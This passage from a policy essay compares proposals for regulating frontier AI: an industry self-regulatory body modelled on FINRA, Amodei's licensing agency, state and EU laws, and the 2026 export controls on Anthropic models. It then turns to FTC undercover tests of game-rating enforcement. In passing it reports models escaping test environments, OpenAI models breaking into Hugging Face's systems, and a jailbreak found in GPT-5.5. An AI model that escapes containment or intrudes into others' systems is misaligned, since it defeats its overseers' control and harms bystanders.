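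"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer could comply by handing over its model the evening before release. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes the period as at least 30 days, which would be a much stricter rule. Hassabis also set no date for making the voluntary testing compulsory, although he told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the technology behind current AI, accepted the pragmatic case for a voluntary start but told Kahn that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules.

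Other industry leaders were more supportive. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both called the plan thoughtful, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked for something stronger, a government agency like the one that regulates aviation. Even David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser and usually an opponent of regulation, thought an industry body would be better than direct government control.

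Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan. According to Claims Journal's version of the story, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, the new body would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, but Trump had not yet seen it. Bloomberg could not find out how the body would test models or who would fund it. The administration did not agree on any such oversight, so the companies' planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI has no supervisor.

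By then Thomas had written a second article, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), which specifies much of what the companies and the Treasury had left vague.

| Proposal | Developers covered | Supervisor | Before a release | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, June | Those above 10^26 training operations, until a test of capability replaces this | Commerce, Treasury or Energy, among other options | Developer attests that it followed its own framework | Industry |
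| Hassabis, July | Those whose models reach set benchmark scores | Federal government, no agency named | Voluntary review at first, later a compulsory test | Mostly industry |
| Plan Bessent helped develop, July | Undisclosed | SEC | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Thomas, July | Those at or above 10^26 training operations, until a test of capability replaces this | New agency within the Commerce Department | Model must pass the body's tests | Levy on providers of computing power |

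### Thomas's design

Thomas wants Congress to bind every frontier developer to the industry body's rules. American developers would vote and could win seats on the board, while foreign developers would have to comply without a vote, much as foreign companies that list shares in New York follow rules they didn't help write. Cloud companies could offer a closed foreign model only after the body had certified it. A business deploying an open-weight model would have to choose one from a register of models that had passed safety tests, and the supervisor, not the industry body, would set the rules for these models. Thomas concedes that a determined individual could still reach an unapproved model, but he expects the rules to cover most business use.

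In April he wanted every member company to have its own seat. By July he preferred elected industry governors, because that would make it harder for one company to push a rule that mainly hurt its rivals. Independent governors would outnumber them by two or three. A new independent governor would need the votes of a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents, and the supervisor could veto the choice. Only the board could remove a governor, and terms would be staggered and last more than four years, so a new president could not replace everyone at once.

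The double vote should produce governors whom developers respect. But it would also let the companies block any independent candidate they expected to be strict, giving them a lot of influence over the governors who are supposed to outvote them. Letting the sitting independents choose, subject to the supervisor's veto, would avoid this, though the companies might then trust the board less.

Thomas expects that a body under no pressure would write one set of rules that satisfied the law and then stop. The supervisor could therefore request a rule on a subject by a deadline and impose its own if the response was inadequate. If models keep getting out of test environments, as Anthropic's did, the supervisor could give the industry until March to write a containment rule, and developers would know that officials would write one in April if they stalled. The September accord has no such fallback.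 To stop a politically motivated supervisor from abusing this power, the law would limit the subjects the supervisor could regulate, require public comment and stated reasons, and let courts review disputes.

The body's examiners would audit how developers choose training data, train their models and monitor them after release. They would be separate from the staff who design the tests. A model would have to pass those tests even if the developer meant to use it only internally. This addition is important because several of the incidents companies disclosed in 2026 happened before release. The body would impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing or closer monitoring, and leave large fines and the suspension of released models mostly to the supervisor. A developer could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor and then to a federal court.

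Good examiners are expensive. Thomas assumes that a first-class AI engineer earns about $1 million a year, more than Congress allows civil servants to earn. He would raise the money through a levy on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their users. No single developer could then threaten to withhold its contribution. Funders and developers would not be fully separate, however, because Google both sells computing power and builds frontier models.

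He admits that Congress could in theory give a public regulator high salaries, industry funding and quicker procedures. But he argues that Congress has never done so, while it has given them to supervised industry bodies several times, in fields including finance and electricity.

### Who would have to join

The threshold is 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion arithmetic steps, performed in training a model. Thomas says that only a handful of models on the market reach it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. These figures make the threshold look badly placed. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent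 growth in capability.

Anthropic would probably still have to join, because a single model above the threshold makes its developer a member, and Kaplan was describing only most of Anthropic's models. Thomas leaves open whether a member's smaller models would need to pass the tests. A larger gap is that a company that trains all its models efficiently could build one as dangerous as any member's and remain outside. Thomas would let the supervisor designate companies case by case, but he intends this for newcomers that have plainly organised themselves to evade the rules, and a company with better algorithms hasn't evaded anything. Kaplan also said that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models had typically been too high, so a supervisor would need developers' own records to know which companies were above the threshold.

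Thomas himself calls computation an imprecise measure and wants the supervisor to replace it in time. Google accepts it only as a placeholder, and Hassabis instead defines frontier models by their benchmark scores. Kaplan's figures support Hassabis's approach, or at least a rule that admits any developer who meets either test. But capability tests have defects too. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, point out that models soon reach the top of existing benchmarks and that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Developers can also calculate the computation they will use before training begins, but they can't be sure what the finished model will be able to do. Still, dangerous abilities seem a better basis for safety rules than computation, even though they can only be measured roughly.

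Hassabis would let the standards body decide where to draw the line. Thomas would leave that decision to the supervisor, because existing members could otherwise set the boundary to suit themselves. Thomas's argument is stronger on this point.

### Capture by the companies

The obvious danger of a body that companies fund and help to run is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is meant to check. Kahn reports such complaints about FINRA. Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of putting the brokerages that fund it ahead of investors. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply properly. PEGI's €5,000 fines for undisclosed loot boxes are open to the same criticism.

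FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors. In the first year it applied the label to no firms, although SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities disputes, found at least 13 that it thought deserved it. SLCG may have counted generously, because its clients bring it work about bad brokers, but FINRA's total of zero would be right only if SLCG were wrong about all 13.

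Nguyen and colleagues compare an industry-funded AI body to the credit-rating agencies. Issuers paid those agencies to rate their securities, and the public lost trust in the ratings in the 2008 financial crisis. Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that a public majority on the board is enough, because public governors can develop conflicts of interest over time, a problem they call "composition drift".

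Thomas answers that companies will try to influence any regulator and already lobby in private, whereas an industry body would have to propose its rules in public and take comments. He does not think large developers could use costly rules to keep out small ones, since training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars. He also expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members. A supervisor can watch a dozen companies much more closely than 3,000, and Bernie Madoff, whose investment fraud went undetected for years, could hide among thousands of brokers. But a dozen companies can also collude more easily. Thomas counts on each developer wanting its rivals examined, but developers may want this less when they consider that they will be examined too.

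His main protection is the independent majority, and FINRA is trying to give up its own. On 2 November 2026 it asked the SEC to approve a smaller board on which industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two. The industry could also hold majorities on the committees for nominations and regulatory policy. According to Bureaucracy Times, FINRA argues that the dealers' association removed the conflict of interest behind the 1996 settlement when it sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that FINRA's professional staff, independent adjudicators and the SEC would still protect its independence. The point about Nasdaq is fair, but brokers still pay FINRA's bills and have to obey its rules, so those conflicts remain. If Congress copied FINRA for AI, it would be wise to write the public majority into the statute, so that the body and its supervisor could not agree to remove it.

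Nguyen and colleagues would change the funding as well as the board. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, but not for the standards that define a safe model. Organisations with a record of public-interest work, such as the research institute RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology, would do the testing. Each company would sign a multi-year agreement that tied its funding to access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. This plan would separate developers from the people who judge them more than Thomas's levy would. Somebody outside the industry would also have to pay for the standards indefinitely, and the article names no such donor.

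Steele (2026) draws a harsher lesson from finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, arguing that self-regulatory bodies can have a narrow role but should not replace public oversight.

Capture would also damage the body's standing abroad. Kevin Frazier suggests in another paper that other nations may accept an independent evaluator more readily than one the US government runs alone (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). Nguyen and colleagues expect allies to be reluctant to accept an American body that the industry funds, and they would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. The two views are compatible if the evaluator is independent of both the companies and Washington. None of the companies' plans yet guarantees that independence.

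### Drift into government control

The Cato Institute article warns of the opposite failure. It argues that since 1934 a private regulator has slowly become an arm of the government. Each lapse by the industry gave Congress or the SEC a reason to tighten supervision, and each new approval, appeal and procedure took away some of the speed that had justified a private body. An AI body that could keep a product worth billions off the market would attract the same demands for supervision and procedure.

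Thomas's own proposals partly support this. In April he wanted minor changes, such as an updated benchmark, to take effect at once. In July he wrote that the supervisor must approve every new rule, because the courts require it. He hopes that limiting the supervisor's edits and requiring reasons would keep it from taking over the drafting, but such procedures also take time.

Nguyen and colleagues fear that secrecy could also turn the body into an appendage of the intelligence agencies. They observe that no FINRA inspection has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset, whereas a test of an AI model's hacking ability easily could. The body would also be a prime target for spies, since it would hold unreleased models from every leading developer. Nguyen and colleagues propose deciding in advance which findings are public, which go only to the developer and which are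 classified, and letting intelligence officials advise on the tests but not write them.

The Cato Institute would divide the work among several private bodies, each under an agency with expertise in the field. A cybersecurity body might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and a biological risk body to the Department of Health and Human Services. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department that tests models, would decide which models count as frontier models and set a minimum standard for the evaluations. Specialists could compete to develop better tests, and no single body would have enough power to attract a takeover.

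Dividing oversight among several bodies suits a model built for one purpose better than a general one. A frontier model can write computer code and explain biology, so its developer would have to satisfy several bodies before each release. The article warns that developers might look for the most lenient body. It also assigns no agency to the risk that a model escapes its developer's control, although it opens with such incidents. Some of the drift it criticizes was an improvement, as it concedes. Investors would probably not have been better off if the SEC had left Nasdaq's dealers alone in 1996.

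### Constitutional limits

Under the private nondelegation doctrine in American constitutional law, Congress may let a private body help regulate only if the body remains subordinate to public officials who keep the final authority. The Cato Institute cites *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, in which a federal appeals court concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a member through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. The body that regulates horse racing has faced similar challenges.

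Thomas designed his proposal with this doctrine in mind. The supervisor would approve the rules, and could edit them or itself take action against a developer. These powers answer the delegation objection reasonably well, but they add to the government control that worries Cato.

The Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates against what it sees as excessive government power, raises a constitutional objection that closer government supervision would not resolve. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) argues that people who write regulations, examine firms and enforce federal law exercise the president's executive power. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, senior officials of this kind need the Senate's consent, and junior ones must be appointed in a way that Congress has authorised. FINRA's officials were appointed in neither way, so Morgan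 considers FINRA unconstitutional and thinks a similar regulator for AI would be too. His foundation made this argument in court in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. It is an advocate's argument, not a ruling, and FINRA and its predecessor have regulated brokers for more than 80 years.

If the courts accepted Morgan's argument, however, Thomas's plan would lose the feature he values most, governors whom the president can't remove. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of most agencies, and Morgan thinks that governors with this much executive power must be removable too. Thomas's suggestion that the statute might name the first independent governors would help Morgan's case, because Congress cannot appoint executive officers.

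An industry body with narrower powers would be more likely to survive a legal challenge. The Cato Institute proposes that private experts write standards, test models and carry out audits. A federal agency would make any decision to punish a developer or suspend a model, or would promptly review the decision before it took effect.

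## The case for a public regulator that can block a release

Supporters of a public regulator would give private experts a smaller role than the Cato Institute would. They want the government to set the safety standard and keep a model off the market until it meets that standard. The best-known supporter, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an airliner's design before the airliner can carry passengers. Other critics of self-regulation also want the final authority to be public, though some favor a different kind of regulation.

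### Bystanders, competition and conflicts of interest

Most faulty products hurt the people who buy them, and those people can sue or buy from someone else next time. A frontier model can also hurt people who have no dealings with its developer. Hugging Face was a bystander when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, and patients would be bystanders if a criminal attacked their hospital's computers with a model's help. A developer pays for only part of such damage, so it has too little reason to prevent the rest. Tom Wheeler thinks the same problem has already occurred on the internet, and his Brookings article on the lessons of the 1996 Telecommunications Act describes pushing costs onto others as a tactic of the dominant platforms.

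Competition adds to the problem by punishing careful developers, Thomas argues in Lawfare. His example is Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee and cited its rivals. Voluntary rules do little about this, since the developer most inclined to cut corners is the least likely to sign up. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) describes a voluntary code as only as good as its weakest link.

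An industry body with compulsory membership could bind every developer, but it would have to discipline the companies that fund it. Steele, the US Treasury's assistant secretary for financial institutions until January 2024, would give such a body only a narrow role. He fears a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

The 2008 financial crisis gives him some support. From 2004 the five largest American investment banks let the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervise their parent companies under a voluntary programme. By late September 2008 one of the five had gone bankrupt and two had agreed to emergency sales. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, closed the programme and said that "voluntary regulation does not work". But the supervisor was a public agency, so the episode is better evidence against letting companies opt in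 to supervision than against letting an industry run its own regulatory body.

In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, calls self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and asks Congress to act. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, finds that hardly any attempts at self-regulation in technology have succeeded.

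Part of the case for a public regulator concerns who is entitled to set safety standards. A standard determines how much risk the public has to accept in return for the benefits of AI, and the public did not elect the companies. *Fear Itself* (Wilkins, 2026) calls for democratic oversight that includes workers and civil society. Wheeler writes in another article for Brookings, "Power does not regulate itself." The objection to companies setting the standard would hold even if an industry body did its work well. But it doesn't establish which public arrangement is best, and a supervised industry body would partly address it because an elected government would make the final decision.

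### Amodei's proposal

Anthropic used to ask for much less. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 the company could foresee dangerous models but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A detailed law might have forced developers into a lot of useless paperwork while missing the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results, which would give legislators information on which to base later laws.

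Amodei thinks that moment has come. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. He expects biological risks to follow soon, and perhaps models that act against their developers' wishes. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and medicines, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly.

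The companion proposal, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gives the details. The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only if the developer earned over $500 million a year from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. In Amodei's version, a qualified outsider would test each such model for four risks:

- help with cyberattacks
- help with biological weapons
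- loss of human control over the model
- automation of AI research, which could make the other three arrive sooner

The government would then consider the results and could stop the release, or reverse it if the model was already out. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and promptly report safety incidents.

Anthropic's threshold is a tenth of the one Thomas proposed for his industry body, so it would catch more of the efficiently trained models that Kaplan described. The company-size tests spare start-ups the cost of compliance, which largely weakens the objection that licensing would burden small companies. But they would also exempt a small developer with an unusually dangerous model, and such developers will become more common if training keeps getting cheaper.

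The proposals are less clear about how soon the government would get its veto. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Amodei wants an agency that can block a release "from Day 1", whereas Hassabis would start with voluntary reviews. But Anthropic writes that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach and tighten it as models advance and more evaluators become available. Since Hassabis expects his tests to become compulsory, the two men are closer on timing than they first appear, though they still differ on who should run the system. OpenAI's plan is weaker than either man's because its evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

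Aviation also shows that a public regulator with the power to ground an aircraft can end up relying on what the company tells it, much as the ESRB does when it rates a game from the publisher's video. The FAA lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the certification work, partly because it lacks the staff to do it all. Boeing's employees did much of this work for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation blamed both Boeing and the FAA's weak oversight.

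### Licences and ordinary product rules

*Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) proposes a licence for every frontier model. A technical agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set the standards, with advice from industry, academics and civil society. Approved independent auditors would check the model against those standards, and a designated government body would issue the licence. Serious violations could bring criminal as well as civil penalties. The rules would bind whoever provides the model to the public, so that a developer and the business deploying its model could not blame each other.

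Their most original suggestion is to treat a submitted audit as approved after a set time unless the government acts, as in American merger review. This would protect developers from endless delay, but an agency with too few staff would let models through without reading their audits. The deadline therefore works only if Congress funds enough staff to review audits in time.

Wheeler's position is harder to classify. In September, he argued in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler, 2026) that AI developers' decisions need to serve the public interest. But the 2024 Brookings article he co-wrote described the government "less as a dictator of practices" than as an overseer of standards that companies and civil society would develop together, and it named FINRA as one model. He objects mainly to rules that nobody outside the industry can enforce, so a strong, supervised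 body might satisfy him.

Alexander Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and worked on AI policy in the Biden administration, would regulate AI much like any other product. In an interview with Farrar (2026), in *Harvard Expert*, he says that governments should decide what the technology is for, then set incentives and hold its makers accountable. He takes the danger of rogue AI agents seriously but thinks frontier models get disproportionate attention, because most people will encounter AI in areas like health care, work and education. He does not ask for an agency that approves each release. His approach would cover many of the everyday harms that Google's plan leaves to other laws.

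### The laws that already exist

Companies that build frontier models already have some legal duties. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on AI safety, and Amodei says Anthropic helped pass all three. The European Union's AI Act covers any developer that offers a model in the EU market.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | None required |
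| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | None required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to the other two states | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks; protect the model from theft; report serious incidents | Commission can evaluate a model itself |

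California's law places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. A promise that a company could once drop quietly becomes a legal duty, although the company still decides what to promise and can revise the framework if it publishes its reasons. The developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. Kaplan's figures suggest that this requirement does not cover most of the Claude models released in 2026, because the law counts a model as frontier only if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

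New York has opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and its reporting deadline is much tighter than California's. Illinois requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which no other state had done, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois law, as Beier and MacCarthy note. The law should produce a finished, dated audit by 2028, whereas the September accord has so far only promised one.

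None of the three states makes a developer wait for permission to release a model. A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would require outside audits nationwide. But the power Anthropic wants to give the government goes beyond both current law and the bills before Congress in June.

The European system is an example of co-regulation. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk" and sets the developer's duties in general terms. A code of practice, published by the European Commission in July 2025, fills in the details. Independent experts drafted it, and developers, academics and campaigners commented on several versions, so the industry had less control over it than European publishers have over PEGI's code. Developers who follow its safety chapter write a safety framework, decide in advance how much risk is acceptable,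 bring in outside evaluators in most cases and send the Commission a report on each model.

Signing the code is voluntary, and a developer that signs can use it to show that it is obeying the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Refusing changed little for Meta, which still has the same legal duties and must show the Commission another way of meeting them. By contrast, Meta will have no obligations to the planned American standards authority if it does not join.

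The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a dangerous model, and can fine the developer if it refuses. Europe therefore already has half of the power Amodei wants, but a developer does not need approval before releasing a model. Withdrawal may be enough to limit the damage from a model that a company runs on its own servers. It is far less useful for an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

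### Staff, speed and queues

A regulator that judges models needs people who understand them, and AI companies can pay those people far more than a government can. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the knowledge gap between regulators and companies is even wider in AI than in finance and will probably grow. Financial supervisors at least know which kinds of risk to look for.

Pascal answers that officials don't need a deep technical understanding of AI, because they understand people and what matters to them. This is a good answer to the claim that legislators should leave the subject alone, but it doesn't help an official decide whether a model's safeguards against making pathogens are good enough. Amodei offers a more practical reply, that a government agency could run the tests itself or authorise and inspect private organisations to run them. With private testers, the agency would need only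 enough experts to judge the evidence rather than produce all of it. Britain's AI Security Institute, which found the universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, also shows that a government can hire capable testers.

The Institute for Security and Technology observes that most of what OpenAI's plan needs does not exist yet, including agreed thresholds and institutions to assess the models, and that policymakers would have to build much of it. The same is true of Anthropic's plan. If developers choose and pay the licensed evaluators, the conflict of interest that public regulation was supposed to remove will return.

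Rules can go out of date before they take effect. Wheeler himself warns, in *Governing the AI Transition* (2026), that lawmakers "tend to define tomorrow in terms of what is known today". Amodei has seen this happen inside Anthropic. When the company gave itself a fixed list of safety requirements, he writes, the likely result was that unimportant items took up 95 per cent of the effort, while some of the biggest risks were missing. A company can correct such a list much more easily than Congress can amend a statute. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) cites this difference in speed as a reason to prefer an industry body.

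Supporters of a public regulator can reduce this problem by putting only the lasting parts into the statute. Congress could name the four risks, give the agency the power to block a release, and let it update the tests. Waiting for the technology to settle has drawbacks too. Pascal cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that it always seems either too early to know how to regulate a technology or too late to change it. He thinks governments waited too long with social media.

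David Sacks expects a public regulator to become a bottleneck. Fortune (2026) reports that he called Amodei's idea "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and said it would handicap the United States against China. Fortune replies that many industries thrive under safety regulation. That is true of aviation, but an aircraft stays in production for decades, while a frontier model can lose its lead within months. A six-month delay would therefore harm an AI developer much more than an aircraft maker.

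In the same essay, Amodei complains that a new medicine typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European system, and he fears that AI will produce more drug candidates than regulators can handle. He wants strict tests for AI models and faster ones for the medicines that AI helps to discover. These positions are consistent if models are the greater danger, but Sacks could fairly ask why a new agency would avoid the delays of the old ones. The best available answer is a firm deadline, as Beier and MacCarthy suggest.

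### The export controls on Claude Fable 5

The most serious objection is that a government could use its power over models for political ends. In June 2026, the month of Amodei's essay, the US government showed that it could stop a release without any new law.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model for the general public, on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department used its export powers to order the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and a more capable model, Mythos 5, for foreign nationals, wherever they lived. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the order included Anthropic employees who were foreign nationals. The department was worried that the models could be jailbroken, according to *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models* (Asokan, 2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it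 switched both models off for everyone.

On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for selected government organisations. Four days later it withdrew all the controls, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the decision to security commitments by Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the decision on a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that the models would reach the wrong hands (quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

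Lutnick presented the outcome as a success for cooperation, and he has a point, because Anthropic made commitments within 18 days that it might not have made so quickly with its models still on sale. But nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether the danger justified a worldwide shutdown or whether a private warning would have achieved the same result.

Beier and MacCarthy call the order a "kill switch" and object that the government can use it without published criteria. They want Congress to hold export controls on AI to the same standards as the rest of its AI law. Otherwise, they argue, a president could ignore the new regulator and keep sending letters. Thomas, in Lawfare, concludes that neither the developers nor the government think the improvised approach works, and argues from this for a supervised industry body. Those who would leave safety to the companies see the episode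 as a warning about what officials do with power over models. But Axios reports that even some Trump administration officials privately admit that a completely hands-off policy is untenable.

Amodei's agency could also have stopped Fable 5, since help with cyberattacks is one of his four risks, but only after an outside evaluator had assessed the model and only on grounds listed in the law. Amodei also asks for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, though he doesn't specify them. A court would then have had a standard for reviewing the decision.

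Such limits would not make the agency independent. If Gadinis reads *Trump v. Slaughter* correctly, the president could dismiss its head at will. Wheeler, who once led the Federal Communications Commission, wrote a Guardian article in 2025 about the Trump administration's "weaponization" of that agency, according to his Brookings biography. If a president used the AI regulator in the same way, a developer might lose months of sales before a judge ruled.

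Yet developers could still face this without a regulator, because the Commerce Department would keep the power it used in June. A statute that set narrow grounds for blocking a release, required published reasons and allowed quick appeals would protect them better than current law does, provided that it also stopped the department from using export controls to block releases.

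## Whether anyone can make a company comply

Unlike a public regulator, an industry body usually cannot order a company to keep a product off the market, so it needs another way to make companies follow its rules. There is unusually good evidence on compliance in the games industry, because for 12 years the FTC sent teenagers into shops to check whether the shops were following the ratings.

### Eight rounds of undercover shopping

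No federal law forbids a shop to sell a Mature game to a 13-year-old, so each retailer decides whether to refuse the sale. From 2000 the FTC tested shops and cinemas by paying a contractor to recruit 13- to 16-year-olds across the country. A parent took each teenager to a shop or cinema but stayed out of the transaction. The teenager tried to buy a Mature game, a CD with a warning label for explicit content, or a ticket to an R-rated film, which people under 17 may see only with an adult. Later tests added DVDs. The teenagers sent in their receipts and reported whether the cashier had asked their age.

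According to the FTC's *Mystery Shopper Survey and Parent-Child Survey*, 321 of the 380 teenagers in the first round (just under 85 per cent) bought the game. In the Entertainment Merchants Association's *FTC Survey*, a retailers' representative recalled that the industry had been "unpleasantly surprised". After the second round, in 2001, the FTC concluded that retailers had made few changes.

The table gives the percentage of teenagers who managed to buy each product. The first six rounds come from a 2009 FTC report and the last two from an FTC announcement in March 2013.

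| Round | Mature games | R-rated cinema tickets | R-rated DVDs | Explicit CDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85 | 46 | not tested | 85 |
| 2001 | 78 | 48 | not tested | 90 |
| 2003 | 69 | 36 | 81 | 83 |
| 2005–06 | 42 | 39 | 71 | 76 |
| 2008 | 20 | 35 | 47 | 56 |
| 2009 | 20 | 28 | 54 | 72 |
| 2010–11 | 13 | 33 | 38 | 64 |
| 2012 | 13 | 24 | 30 | 47 |

Games started with the same record as CDs and a much worse one than cinemas, but by 2008 they had the best record of all. The FTC sent shoppers to 406 game shops in the winter of 2005–06 and to between 250 and 278 in each of the next three rounds. With 250 visits, the margin of error is about five points either way, so chance cannot explain a fall of 72 percentage points.

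A change of method explains a little of the improvement. Until 2008 the teenagers went to their nearest shop. After that, the FTC divided the visits among chains by market share. By then the chains were stricter than small shops, so the new method made the results look better. But the chains had also become much stricter than they used to be. In 2000 nine large retailers sold the game in 88 per cent of attempts, compared with 77 per cent at all the other shops. By the winter of 2005–06, the FTC found that national chains sold it in 35 per cent of attempts, and local and regional shops in 63 per cent.

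Between those two rounds, in December 2003, the game retailers' trade association announced a campaign to enforce the ratings. Its members sold about 85 per cent of all games in the United States, so a few head offices could change how most games were sold. The campaign may not deserve all the credit, since legislators were pushing to ban such sales at the time, as the Los Angeles Times' *Survey* noted.

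### Same shop, different product

Target and Best Buy were evidently able to refuse sales to teenagers, but they did so much more often for Mature games than for R-rated DVDs, although both labels set the age at 17. In 2012 Target refused to sell a Mature game to any of the 37 teenagers who tried to buy one, but sold an R-rated DVD to 51 per cent of those who tried. In 2008 Best Buy turned away 80 per cent of the teenagers who wanted a game and 38 per cent of those who wanted an R-rated DVD (FTC, 2008).

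By 2009, all eight big game retailers that the FTC asked had a policy against selling Mature games to under-17s, and at seven of them the cash register prompted the cashier to ask for photo identification. Only three of seven big DVD retailers had a comparable policy. Most of the game retailers also belonged to the ESRB's Retail Council, which sends its own undercover shoppers into members' stores twice a year.

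A store policy alone didn't always prevent sales to minors. Kmart and Borders both had rules against selling explicit CDs to under-17s, but in 2009 teenagers bought them there about as easily as anywhere else. Register prompts could fail too. A Toys "R" Us lawyer told an FTC workshop in 2003 that the company's registers prompted cashiers to check anyone who looked younger than 25, but in 2009, 8 of 18 undercover shoppers were able to buy a Mature-rated game at its stores. In the FTC's 2010–11 round, the chain sold to only about one in ten. Regular testing, with the FTC publishing each chain's results, probably helped, although the surveys can't separate its effect from that of everything else the retailers did.

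The FTC's work also checked the industry's own figures. The ESRB reported that its Retail Council members refused 80 per cent of underage shoppers in November 2008, and the FTC got the same figure in its rounds before and after. An outsider therefore has good reason to believe the ESRB on this point. The White House's testing framework for AI models is secret, so it gives the public no such check.

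At the 2003 workshop, Daphne White, who ran a campaign group called the Lion & Lamb Project, argued that shops would try harder if they faced fines, as they do for selling tobacco or alcohol to children. Games were a counterexample, because the share of teenagers who could buy them on undercover visits fell to 13 per cent without any fines. CDs support her argument better, because music retailers were still selling to almost half of the teenagers after 12 years of undercover visits and public criticism.

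### What the surveys left out

The teenagers were testing whether cashiers would sell to them. Their success rate doesn't show whether a game deserved its Mature rating, whether the publisher had disclosed everything in it, or how many children got the game from a parent or an older friend.

The surveys also covered only physical shops, as Digital Trends pointed out in 2013. When the FTC checked six retailers' websites in 2009, all six would sell a Mature game to someone paying with a gift card, which a child could buy with cash. Three of the sites asked buyers to certify their age, but a child could lie. Much of the trade has moved to downloads since the last survey, in spring 2012, so 13 per cent is a poor guide to how easily a teenager can get a Mature game today.

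The FTC did examine publishers' behaviour in one area, advertising. The ESRB's code forbids advertising Mature games on television programmes where at least 35 per cent of the audience is under 17, and in magazines or on websites where at least 45 per cent is. Publishers rarely broke the television and magazine rules. But at the workshop Lara Mahaney of the Parents Television Council objected that virtually no prime-time programme has an audience that young. Patricia Vance of the ESRB had herself said that young people made up 15 per cent or less of the audience even for the Super Bowl. Publishers could thus keep the rule while advertising to millions of children, and a high rate of compliance means little if a rule requires only what companies would have done anyway. The online figures were worse. All 20 Mature games that the FTC checked for 2006 had advertisements on websites popular with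 under-17s, and so did 8 of 20 in 2008.

### Console makers and shops as gatekeepers

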